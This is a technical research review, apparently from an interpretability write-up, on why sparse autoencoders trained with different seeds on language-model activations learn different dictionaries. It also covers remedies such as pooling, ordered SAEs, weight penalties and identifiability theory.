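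The hypothesis has two versions. In the shifted-cuts version, latents tile a curve, and the boundaries between them fall in different places for different seeds. In the rotated-axes version, a few latents span a flat subspace, and their directions within it differ between seeds. Evidence for the rotated-axes version doesn't establish the shifted-cuts version.

Both versions predict that latents without individual counterparts together cover the same part of activation space in every seed. The shifted-cuts version also predicts that many of these latents respond to things that vary continuously, such as dates and ages, and that a latent in one SAE shares its inputs with two neighbouring latents in the other. If the curve stays the same, narrower tiles should match better across SAEs, because neighbouring tiles then point in more similar directions.

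### A shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the prediction about activation space on their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions a set of decoder directions occupies, using the effective rank:

$$\text{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The columns of $X$ are the decoder directions, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the set extends along each of its main axes. If the directions spread evenly over $r$ perpendicular axes, the effective rank is $r$. Larger sets can spread over more axes, so the comparison used samples of equal size.

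| Reappearance probability | Effective rank as a share of 768 dimensions | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

Unstable latents therefore occupy a smaller subspace than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then took the $r$ main axes of one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable latents lay along them. The share was almost as large as it was for the second SAE's own main axes. A simple classifier could also identify unstable latents from their decoder directions, and it worked about as well on a seed it was not trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached about 0.73, whereas calling every latent unstable would score below 0.2.

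Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that much of the seed dependence may come from mixing directions differently within a shared subspace. Their result fits this hypothesis, but it could also fit if the unstable latents were just noise in the dimensions where GPT-2's activations vary. If each seed drew 1,600 unstable latents at random from the same 450 dimensions, the closest match in one seed to a given latent in another would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. Practically none of the latents would match, but the two sets would still span the same subspace.

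The subspace is also very large. A circle occupies two dimensions, and the bending curve used earlier to illustrate shifted tilings occupies eight, so 450 dimensions could hold more than 50 such curves, or no curves at all. The effective rank of the whole set of unstable latents can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to check whether the latents form small groups that each span a few dimensions.

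A rough count makes fine tiling look unlikely. The main GPT-2 dictionary has about 1,600 unstable latents, or three for each dimension they occupy, whereas 24 tiles on a circle, which spans two dimensions, would be 12 per dimension. Three is closer to the two latents per axis that an SAE needs to span a flat subspace, since its activations can't be negative. This average fits rotated axes better than shifted cuts, though some curves could still be densely tiled, and stable latents might tile a curve together with unstable ones.

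### Twenty directions in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example to check that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. They made a dictionary of 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were generic, and the other 20 all lay in one plane:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows of $D$ are the 80 generic directions. $V$ contains two vectors that span the plane, and $U$ contains the other 20 directions' coordinates in that plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen rows, all with coefficient 1. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with several seeds on these activations.

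The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly in every run, but latents assigned to the 20 directions in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25. The same difference appeared with other dimensions of the shared subspace and other numbers of active directions.

This rate is strangely low. At a cutoff of 0.7, a latent in the plane matches any other latent within an arc of about 91°, or a quarter of the circle. If the other SAE had just one latent in the plane, at a random angle, the chance of a match would already be 0.25. With 20 such latents it would be above 0.99:

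$$1 - (1 - 0.253)^{20} \approx 0.997$$

Four evenly spaced latents would be enough to guarantee a match. So in at least some of the SAEs, most of the latents assigned to the plane must point partly or wholly out of it.

Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the low rate, but one plausible reason is that an SAE doesn't need 20 latents to represent a plane. Three well-placed latents can reconstruct any point in it with at most two active at once, so the others can represent directions outside the plane. If five of the 20 latents lay in the plane and always matched, and the other 15 never matched, the rate would be 0.25.

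The other possible reason is that each latent mixes a direction in the plane with something else. Suppose a fraction $c^2$ of its squared length lies in the plane, and the corresponding latent in another run has the same fraction but a different, perpendicular remainder. If the parts in the plane are an angle $\Delta$ apart, the cosine between the latents is

$$c^2\cos\Delta$$

No angle can raise this to 0.7 if $c^2$ is below 0.7. Mixing would not be surprising here, because each input contains 1.6 of the plane's directions on average, and half of all inputs contain at least two, which add up to a single point in the plane. The published diagnostics fit partial mixing, because the learned subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces are.

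So the example isn't simply a case of SAEs choosing different axes in a plane they have all found. It is even weaker evidence about cut points, because the 20 true directions are separate points with nothing between them. Unlike an evenly populated curve, this data set has a correct set of directions, which the SAEs did not find.

In a further test, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the missing directions. They selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the unstable latents had been. But when the researchers fixed these centres in the decoder and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve. The wrong directions may therefore do as well as the right ones on the SAE's training objective. This supports the half of the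 hypothesis that different solutions can reconstruct equally well, but it also shows that solutions with similar reconstruction need not be equally faithful to the data.

### Spelling, not dates

If shifted cut points caused most of the disagreement, unstable latents should often represent ranges of time, temperature and the like. Gerasimov and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to explain GPT-2 latents from texts on which they fire. They kept explanations with a detection score above 0.7 and counted how often certain words appeared in them.

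| Word in the explanation | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents mostly concern spelling, capitals and punctuation, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often concern phrases and grammar, such as reflexive pronouns or "no longer". The difference is so consistent that GPT-5, given 100 explanations labelled by group but not told what the groups were, sorted 88 of 100 new ones correctly. The published examples of unstable latents include no dates, ages or temperatures.

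This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, at least for GPT-2. One could reply that an explanation such as "numbers starting with 194" would count as spelling even if the latent covered the 1940s, or that spelling might have a geometry of its own. Michaud and colleagues wondered whether the second was true of some Gemma Scope latents that fire on single letters or digits, but nobody has shown it.

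The examples suggest a different kind of arbitrary division, in which the SAE groups separate fragments instead of cutting up a continuous curve. One unstable latent responds to words starting with "wa", "por" or "po", and another to names or fragments beginning with "Alfred", "styl", "transc" or "University". GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and this SAE has 16,384 latents, so the SAE can't give each rare fragment its own latent. It has to group some of them or leave them out, and many groupings may give about the same loss. Different seeds could then produce different groupings, just as they could produce different sets of cuts on an even circle.

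### Crowded latents reappear more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, came close to testing the hypothesis directly. They expected every seed to find an isolated direction, because no other direction could replace it, and crowded regions to leave room for rotation. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

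They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a counterpart above 0.7 in both other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in neither. The result was the opposite of what they expected. With 64 latents active, crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816. (This is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5.)

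A crowded latent could simply have more chances to match something nearby. To test this, Lim and colleagues rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but breaks its relation to the first. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. When they labelled the closest pairs as stable instead of using that cutoff, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

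Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions tend to match across seeds, while isolated ones often don't. This counts against the intuition that crowded regions give seeds more freedom, but it doesn't rule out every form of the shifted-cuts explanation. On the bending curve in eight dimensions, neighbouring tiles have a cosine of −0.25 when there are 8 tiles and 0.76 when there are 24, and only the 8-tile version leaves latents unmatched after a shift. So if tilings shifted between seeds, they would produce the same pattern.

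Their firing data are more decisive. They correlated each stable latent's activations with those of its best and second-best matches in another SAE. If a tiling had shifted by a quarter of a tile, the typical amount for a random shift, a latent would share three quarters of its inputs with one counterpart and a quarter with the next. For latents that fire rarely, the correlations would be close to those fractions. Both correlations would be higher if the tiles overlapped and activations rose and fell linearly between neighbouring centres.

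| | Best match | Second-best match |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tiles, shifted by a quarter | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Overlapping tiles, shifted by a quarter | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Median measured by Lim and colleagues | 0.90 | At most 0.03 |

Neither tiling fits both measurements. A typical stable latent has one counterpart that fires on nearly the same tokens, and the next-closest latent is almost unrelated to it. Agreement was also higher among the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than among the most isolated (0.87), although a high cosine should mask a shifted tiling most easily in crowded regions.

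Most matched latents in this model are therefore real counterparts, and there is no sign that shifted cuts are widespread. But a median can't rule out a minority of latents that tile curves. The comparison also covers only latents that match, while the hypothesis is mainly meant to explain those that don't. Lim and colleagues did not test the unmatched latents, which a researcher could do by looking, for each one, for two latents in the other SAE that divide its inputs between them.

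### Larger dictionaries should agree more

In most experiments, agreement between seeds falls as the dictionary grows. It should rise if the extra latents only tiled the same curves more finely, so finer tiling can't fully explain them.

The obvious reply is that a larger dictionary uses its extra latents for rarer features. Some of these may be curves that the smaller dictionary did not represent, and a curve covered by only a few latents would be tiled coarsely.

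The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues makes it possible to check how far this reply goes. In the model, $\alpha$ measures how quickly features become rarer and $\beta$ how quickly extra latents lower the loss on one feature. The best allocation gives the $i$-th most common feature a number of latents proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the share of the dictionary that belongs to features with fewer than $m$ latents each is approximately

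$$1 - m^{-(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, half of all latents belong to features with fewer than eight latents, whether the dictionary has ten thousand or ten million. New coarse tilings appear at the same rate as old ones become fine, so agreement should stay constant. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, common curves take a growing share of the latents and agreement should rise. The reply can therefore explain why agreement doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse.

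Agreement could still fall if rarer manifolds bend more sharply than common ones, or if training fails to find the best allocation. There is no evidence yet about how sharply rare manifolds bend. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs stopped tiling after about two latents per dimension when a point's distance from the centre varied. If this holds more generally, extra latents would have to go to other features, and cut points would not explain why those latents disagree.

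### Other causes of disagreement

Composition may explain some of the disagreement. If one SAE merges "blue" and "square" into a single latent, that latent may have no counterpart in an SAE that keeps them separate. But merging is most useful when few latents are allowed to fire at once, and TopK SAEs usually agree more under those conditions. Composition can still cause disagreement if SAEs trained from different seeds merge different features, but it doesn't seem to drive the overall trend.

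A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on inputs where a more specific latent fires. For example, if a latent for "lion" absorbs "starts with L", the "starts with L" latent stops firing on "lion". The affected words may differ between seeds, in which case the general latents have similar decoder directions but fail to fire on different words.

The specific latents can fail to match as well. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with L" and $s$ a perpendicular direction for the rest of "lion", with strengths $a$ and $b$. A latent that has absorbed the general part points along $ag + bs$, while one that hasn't points along $s$. Their cosine is

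$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

With equal strengths this is 0.707, barely a match, and it drops below 0.7 once the general part is slightly stronger.

Absorption is probably one cause of the mismatches, but not the main one. Many of GPT-2's unstable latents concern the beginnings of words, which suggests absorption. But, as Paulo and Belrose argue, the effects of sparsity and training time are evidence against it. They also found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, although they warn that the usual test was designed for the residual stream and their SAEs were trained on MLP outputs.

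Rare features may get too little training data. The unstable latents in GPT-2 fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, which is about 1.8 million examples in a billion tokens, but many of them could fire far less often than that. Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency was a weak predictor of stability, with an AUROC of 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49, no better than guessing, on GPT-2 Small. But they excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so these figures don't cover the very rarest. Too little data is more likely to matter in large dictionaries, where many latents are that rare, and it would help explain why agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

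Seeds may also disagree because some training runs get stuck in poor solutions. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, though they would have expected these optima to share more latents. Under the cut-point hypothesis, there are also many optima, but they are equally good. Better training should make SAEs from different seeds agree more if some runs get stuck in worse optima, but not if the optima are equally good.

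Nelson and colleagues gave an SAE an encoder that refines its activations over several steps, allowed negative activations, and penalised latents that overlap too much when active together. On synthetic data with a known dictionary of independent random directions, two seeds agreed almost perfectly, with a mean decoder cosine of 0.999. On Pythia 160M, the same design had a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary TopK SAE (0.148 against 0.166), but slightly less agreement between decoders (0.797 against 0.813). Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier, but the Pythia result would look the same if the model's activations had no unique dictionary.

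### When the codes themselves are not unique

Seeds can also disagree when a fixed dictionary allows several codes for the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist, and a few straight directions are enough to build one, so the problem can arise without curves. It can also affect the directions themselves, because training adjusts a latent's direction based on the inputs on which it fires. If two SAEs encode the same activations differently early on, training will push their latents towards different directions.

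To see how much of the difference between codes came from the encoder, Nelson and colleagues replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that chooses latents one at a time for each input. On their simpler synthetic data, with negative activations allowed, this raised the overlap between the active latents of two SAEs from 0.487 to 0.914. The dictionaries were good, but the encoder had chosen latents from them poorly. For TopK SAEs on Pythia, the same replacement lowered the overlap from 0.398 to 0.350. A better choice of latents doesn't increase the overlap between these SAEs, either because their dictionaries differ too much or because the dictionaries allow several good codes for the same input.

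Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree under certain conditions. Reconstruction has to be good, the data have to be varied enough, and the latents active on any two inputs have to satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every choice of activations $z$ on those latents, positive or negative, where $D$ holds the decoder directions. The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer the latents are to being perpendicular.

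A tiled circle can't meet this condition with any $\delta$ below 1. To reconstruct a circle exactly, an SAE has to use two latents at most points, so two inputs from neighbouring arcs involve three latents in one plane. Three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so some nonzero $z$ gives $Dz = 0$. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the rotation argument, in which infinitely many tilings of a circle are equally good. The cut-point hypothesis describes one way an SAE can lose uniqueness, but there are others that don't involve a manifold.

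### Several seeds on known manifolds

A study would settle the matter if it trained ordinary SAEs from several seeds and measured their agreement separately on the latents of a known manifold. No such study has turned up so far. The closest is *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026), which uses a modified kind of SAE called a block-sparse featurizer. It divides its dictionary into small blocks of directions and activates whole blocks, so one block can represent an entire circle.

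Jerpelea and Ananthram generated data from 64 line segments and 64 curved manifolds, each placed at random in 128 dimensions, with four present in every sample. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in their seed, each with 256 three-dimensional blocks. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always had a block that recovered them well. The other shapes were recovered well in only some runs, although each of the 128 features had a single block to itself in at least one run.

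When a feature didn't fit into one block, it nearly always split between two. The two blocks covered nearly perpendicular axes of the manifold rather than different stretches of it, which resembles rotated axes more than shifted cuts. The split also doesn't look as valid as using a single block, which would probably do better because the two blocks would reconstruct the feature best by firing together, and the limit of four active blocks discourages this. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same feature at about the same time, then drifted apart until each covered what the other missed, so training did not favour removing either. They say they don't fully understand why this happens, but training seems to have got stuck in a worse solution.

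Blocks behave differently from single latents, so the experiment needs repeating with ordinary SAEs. The 48 synthetic manifolds of Bhalla and colleagues would be a good place to start. A researcher could train SAEs with twenty different seeds and record the cut points where each latent starts and stops firing along each curve. If the hypothesis is right, the cut points should vary from seed to seed when the data cover a closed curve evenly, and cluster in the gaps when the researcher removes parts of the data.

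The next step would be to study features such as years, ages and temperatures in a real model. The researcher would have to find the relevant latents by how they fire, because Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosines failed to group the latents for colours, weekdays and temperatures correctly. Latents that fire equally often but belong to no known manifold would serve as a control. If cut points matter, the manifold latents should match across seeds less often than the controls, but replacing the whole group from one seed with the whole group from another should change the error little. Replacing one latent at a time should raise the error more, because a latent with shifted cut points leaves a gap on one side and overlaps its neighbour on the other.

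Even a large difference between manifold latents and controls would explain little of the disagreement if few latents belong to manifolds. Let $f$ be the share of latents that represent curved features and $u$ the share without a counterpart. Cut points can explain at most a fraction $f/u$ of the mismatches, and they reach that limit only if they alone prevent every manifold latent from matching. In the Llama 3 8B dictionaries, 70% of latents had no counterpart, so cut points could explain half of the mismatches only if at least 35% of latents represented curved features. Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds without labels and found groups of latents for temperature, colour, political bias and uncertainty in scientific writing, but they haven't estimated what share of a dictionary such groups make up.

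## Can dictionaries be made to agree, and what would agreement show?

SAEs with different seeds can disagree because training can end in any one of many dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well. Most remedies use a constraint or an extra loss term to rule out some of those dictionaries. Pooling instead means training several SAEs as usual and keeping the latents that recur.

### Tying latents to data points

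Fel and colleagues proposed the Archetypal SAE for vision models in 2025. It builds each decoder direction as a weighted average of real activations $a_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j, \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

This constraint keeps latents out of regions that the data never reach. Fel and colleagues found that it made decoder directions more similar across runs, but Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what the dictionary can represent. The evidence for language models is discouraging, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction on text activations and left the method out of their comparison.

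The constraint also does not rule out any direction in the plane when the data evenly cover a circle, because weighted averages of points on a circle fill the whole disc. If the runs still agree, it is because they share the same list of data points.

### Putting latents in order

The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues has to reconstruct activations from its first latent, its first two, its first three and so on. This requirement gives each latent a fixed place in the dictionary. It can also favor one dictionary over another when both have the same ordinary loss. This second effect could raise the number of matches, but the fixed order alone wouldn't, since matching already ignores order.

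Suppose a feature fills a plane, with variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Any two perpendicular directions reconstruct it exactly (if activations can be negative). If one direction has to do as well as possible alone, at an angle $\varphi$ to the long axis, it captures

$$4\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi$$

which is largest at $\varphi = 0$. The long axis comes first in every run. If both variances are equal, as on an even circle, the captured variance is the same at every angle and the order settles nothing.

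Wang and colleagues did find better consistency, with slightly worse reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B. The evidence is less favourable for Matryoshka SAEs, which nest only a few portions of the dictionary. Song and colleagues compared seven SAE types on Pythia 160M, each with the settings that gave it the highest PW-MCC, and TopK and BatchTopK scored higher than Matryoshka. They also scored higher than ReLU with an L1 penalty, though on GPT-2 that order was reversed. Song and colleagues attribute the low L1 score to many rarely firing latents that match poorly.

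### Penalising weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the squared size of the weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W^{\text{enc}}\|^2 + \|W^{\text{dec}}\|^2\right)$$

The decoder directions have a fixed length of one, so only the encoder can shrink. If a latent's contribution to the reconstruction lowers the loss by less than its encoder row adds, the row shrinks to zero.

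On TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 latents active per input, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, but it does not include an ordinary SAE with 1,700 latents to test this.

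The baseline agreement was also unusually low. Without the penalty, the mean maximum cosine was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.20 for random directions. Part of the gain may therefore come from fixing SAEs that had barely converged, and the gain could be smaller for well-trained ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried changing the reconstruction error instead. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little, so it may barely constrain the latents there. With $r$ the reconstruction error vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, they minimised

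$$r^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the usual loss, and larger values weight low-variance directions more heavily. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance dropped substantially.

### Pooling latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success with pooling. They collected the decoder directions of several SAEs and discarded any direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across the runs and used the 16,384 most frequent to initialize a new SAE. After tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough to achieve this.

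Pooling requires training those source SAEs, and it discards latents that only one run found, such as the Supreme Court latent in Pythia. An auditor looking for something rare might prefer the whole pool to its most reproducible part.

Tuning also undid some of the selection. In one run, every chosen latent started with a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, but some had fallen below that after tuning. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that less reproducible directions can help reconstruction. If so, training on the ordinary loss moves SAEs towards some of the latents on which they disagree. The tuning used only two million tokens, 0.2% of the usual training, so longer tuning might bring back more of these less reproducible latents.

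### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues start from the theory of when a sparse code is unique, and change three parts of a TopK SAE to bring it closer to those conditions. The change with the largest effect is also the simplest. Their signed TopK keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, so they can be negative:

$$\text{AbsTopK}_k(u)_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

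One latent can now do the work of an opposite pair, $d$ and $-d$.

They also add a penalty based on the condition in their uniqueness theorem that the latents active on any two inputs must be close to perpendicular, so that no combination of them nearly cancels out. They call this an approximate restricted isometry. The classical version covers every possible set of latents of a given size, which is hopeless to check, while theirs covers only sets that the data produce. If $S$ contains every latent active on at least one of two inputs, and the directions have unit length, the penalty works out as

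$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\ne j \in S}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

This pushes apart only latents that are likely to be active together. In training, Nelson and colleagues approximate $S$ with the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to a single input.

The remaining change is an encoder that revises its activations in five steps instead of computing them in one. The table gives the results on Pythia 160M, with each row adding one change:

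| SAE | Reconstruction error | Mean decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| With the isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The whole gain in agreement comes from signed activations, which also raise the error slightly. The full design's codes lie closer together than TopK's, although its active sets overlap slightly less. Its disagreements are probably concentrated among weakly active latents, which add little to the distance. No version beats TopK on both reconstruction and decoder agreement, so the abstract's claim of lower error and better stability holds only for some measures.

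### Four conditions for a unique dictionary

The $k$ latents active on an input span a flat patch, and an SAE covers a curved manifold with many such patches. Nelson and colleagues' theorem that two SAEs must nearly agree, up to order and sign, has four main conditions:

- The reconstruction error is small on every input.
- The data cover the manifold densely enough. Formally, the activations of each active set must fill a region with positive volume in $k$ dimensions.
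- Latents that occur together are distinct enough, in the sense of the approximate isometry.
- Latents occur in varied combinations. For each latent, some two active sets must share that latent and no other, and any two latents must also appear in active sets that have nothing in common.

The proof first shows that if the error is low, each patch of one SAE lies almost on top of a patch of the other. Where two patches of one SAE meet in a single line, that line is the direction of the latent they share. The matching patches of the other SAE must meet in almost the same line, so that SAE must have almost the same latent.

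Nelson and colleagues corrected the density condition after they checked the proof with a formal proof system and found that their original version was too weak.

Real SAEs have errors far above the required limit. The constants in the proof imply that, even in the most favourable case, the error can be at most about $1/(24\sqrt{k})$ of an activation's length, or 0.7% when 40 latents are active. The best SAE in the table has a squared error of 0.148, which corresponds to an error of 38% of the length. However, the limit is far stricter than necessary, since the SAEs that agreed almost perfectly on synthetic data had an error of about 3%.

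### Can a circle meet the conditions?

The theorem can't apply to an evenly sampled circle, where every rotation of the latents has the same loss. The way the SAE represents the circle determines which of the theorem's conditions fails.

Suppose two perpendicular signed latents span the plane. Reconstruction and the isometry are both perfect. But both latents are active everywhere except at four points. Apart from those points, no two active sets share just one latent, so the condition on varied combinations fails. The whole plane is the only patch, and no second patch intersects it to determine a line. The density condition also fails, because the activations $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ trace a curve with no area. If the feature also varied in strength, the activations would fill an area, but the combinations would still not vary.

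Now suppose four signed latents lie at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and each point uses the two nearest. The active sets are {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. Each set shares one latent with the next, a different one each time, and none with the set opposite. The combinations are now varied enough, but the isometry fails because {1,2} and {2,3} together contain three latents in one plane, as happens with any tiled circle.

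No other arrangement works. If each active set contains at least two of the circle's latents, two sets that share exactly one latent together contain at least three, which is too many for a plane. If only one latent is active at a time, the isometry and the condition on combinations can both hold, but the reconstruction error is too large. With four latents, it reaches 38% at the edges of the arcs, while the theorem allows about 4%.

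Nelson and colleagues regard it as pathological for an SAE to use more active latents than the data have dimensions. That may be fair for whole activations, which combine many features. But if two latents span a circular feature inside those activations and always fire together, they violate the condition on combinations however much everything else varies.

### Agreement by convention

A training method could still make every run divide the circle in the same place, for instance by rewarding the SAE for pointing one latent as closely as possible at a fixed reference direction. All seeds would find the same latents, but the boundaries between them would still be a convention. Similarly, maps place the prime meridian at Greenwich because a conference chose it in 1884, and nothing about the Earth's shape favours Greenwich over Paris.

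The easiest way to make dictionaries agree is to fix the seed, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope. Repeated runs on the same data and hardware would then agree almost perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the model from that agreement. Mutual Feature Regularization, an earlier remedy that Song and colleagues mention, trains several SAEs side by side to learn similar latents, so agreement among them partly measures how well that training worked. Pooling latents across runs has a subtler version of this problem. If every run covers a circle with closely spaced latents, each latent has a close counterpart in every other run. All of them then look reproducible, and the pool keeps whichever directions were processed first.

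To tell a convention from a discovery, a researcher can vary whatever the method holds fixed, such as the sample of data points for an Archetypal SAE or the reference direction for a rule that uses one. A boundary that moves with the choice is conventional, but one that doesn't move may still reflect something else the runs share, such as the tokenizer or the loss, so an intervention on the model is better evidence. In Gupta and colleagues' intervention experiment on the weekdays, for example, a cut in one of the gaps between days corresponds to something in the model, whether or not every SAE finds it.

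### Consistency or usefulness?

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. One reason is that consistency can guide the choice of $k$, the number of latents active at once. Consistency gets worse if $k$ is too low or too high, whereas reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ rises. Consistency matters most for SAEs that many projects share, because a published label for a latent is of little use to people whose own SAE lacks that latent. Song and colleagues accept that, for a one-off study, longer training may be a better use of compute than a second seed.

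Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. They rely on a theorem that two dictionaries must coincide if both reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly and no two $k$-sparse codes ever give the same output. For $N$ latents, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ examples exists. That is about $10^{133}$ examples for 16,384 latents with 20 active, so the theorem explains why agreement is possible in principle but gives no reason to expect it from a real training run. Song and colleagues treat their results on language models as empirical evidence and claim no guarantee.

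Leask and colleagues would rather choose a dictionary by trying several sizes on the task at hand. Paulo and Belrose likewise see an SAE as a useful way to break up activations, not the universal one. If they are right, low consistency isn't necessarily a defect, since two different dictionaries could both serve the task.

The remedies offer some evidence on whether consistency and usefulness go together, and it is mixed:

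- Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE was slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting known concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656). It was worse on a test of removing one concept without disturbing others (0.090 against 0.107).
- Nelson and colleagues' signed TopK SAE, the most consistent in the table, scored 0.330 on removing spurious correlations, and ordinary TopK scored 0.381. They suspect that this test favours SAEs in which zero means that a concept is absent.
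- The weight penalty raised the success rate of steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the output, from 6.3% to 13.0%. But only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid explanation, and the experiment steered only those. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0%.

Consistency is therefore a poor substitute for testing a dictionary on its task. But an auditor also can't tell from good performance on one task whether a second run would have found a latent for deception that the first one missed. Song and colleagues' standard is useful for that purpose, but they point out that it is biased against rare latents, which are the least consistent. Researchers who select for consistency may therefore discard uncommon patterns that matter a great deal.

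They also insist that a consistent dictionary can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

### Groups of latents as the unit

Two runs that choose different axes for a circle disagree about every latent and agree about the plane. This suggests treating the group of latents as the unit, which requires a way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues use the same Ising model that they used to tell capture, shattering and dilution apart. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it doesn't, the model is

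$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ absorbs how often latent $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between latents $i$ and $j$. With only two latents, the coupling has a simple form:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{p_{\text{both}}\;p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{only 1}}\;p_{\text{only 2}}}$$

Suppose each of two latents fires on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, they fire together on 0.01% of tokens and $J$ is 0. If they fire together on 0.5%, $J$ is about 1.3. If they fire together on 0.001%, $J$ is about −0.6.

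With more latents, the Ising model separates direct links from indirect ones. Latents for "flour" and "oven" might fire on the same texts only because both tend to fire alongside a latent for recipes. Simple counts of how often they fire together would link the two, but the Ising model can couple each to the recipe latent and leave the coupling between them near zero.

Bhalla and colleagues group latents whose couplings are strong, whether positive or negative, so the method can find both latents that span a plane and latents that tile a curve. Decoder cosine can miss both kinds of group. Two perpendicular axes of one plane have a cosine of 0, just like two unrelated latents, and latents that tile distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

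Bhalla and colleagues compared measures of similarity on nine latents, the three that best represented each of colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups cleanly, while decoder cosine and the correlation between activations did not. The conditional probability that one latent fires given that another does worked about as well as the Ising model. The test therefore supports using firing patterns, but with only nine latents it gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate Ising model.

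The researchers searched without labels by applying the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. The search found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew to look for. It also found a group that was new to them, for uncertainty in scientific text, which tracks how imprecise a measurement is.

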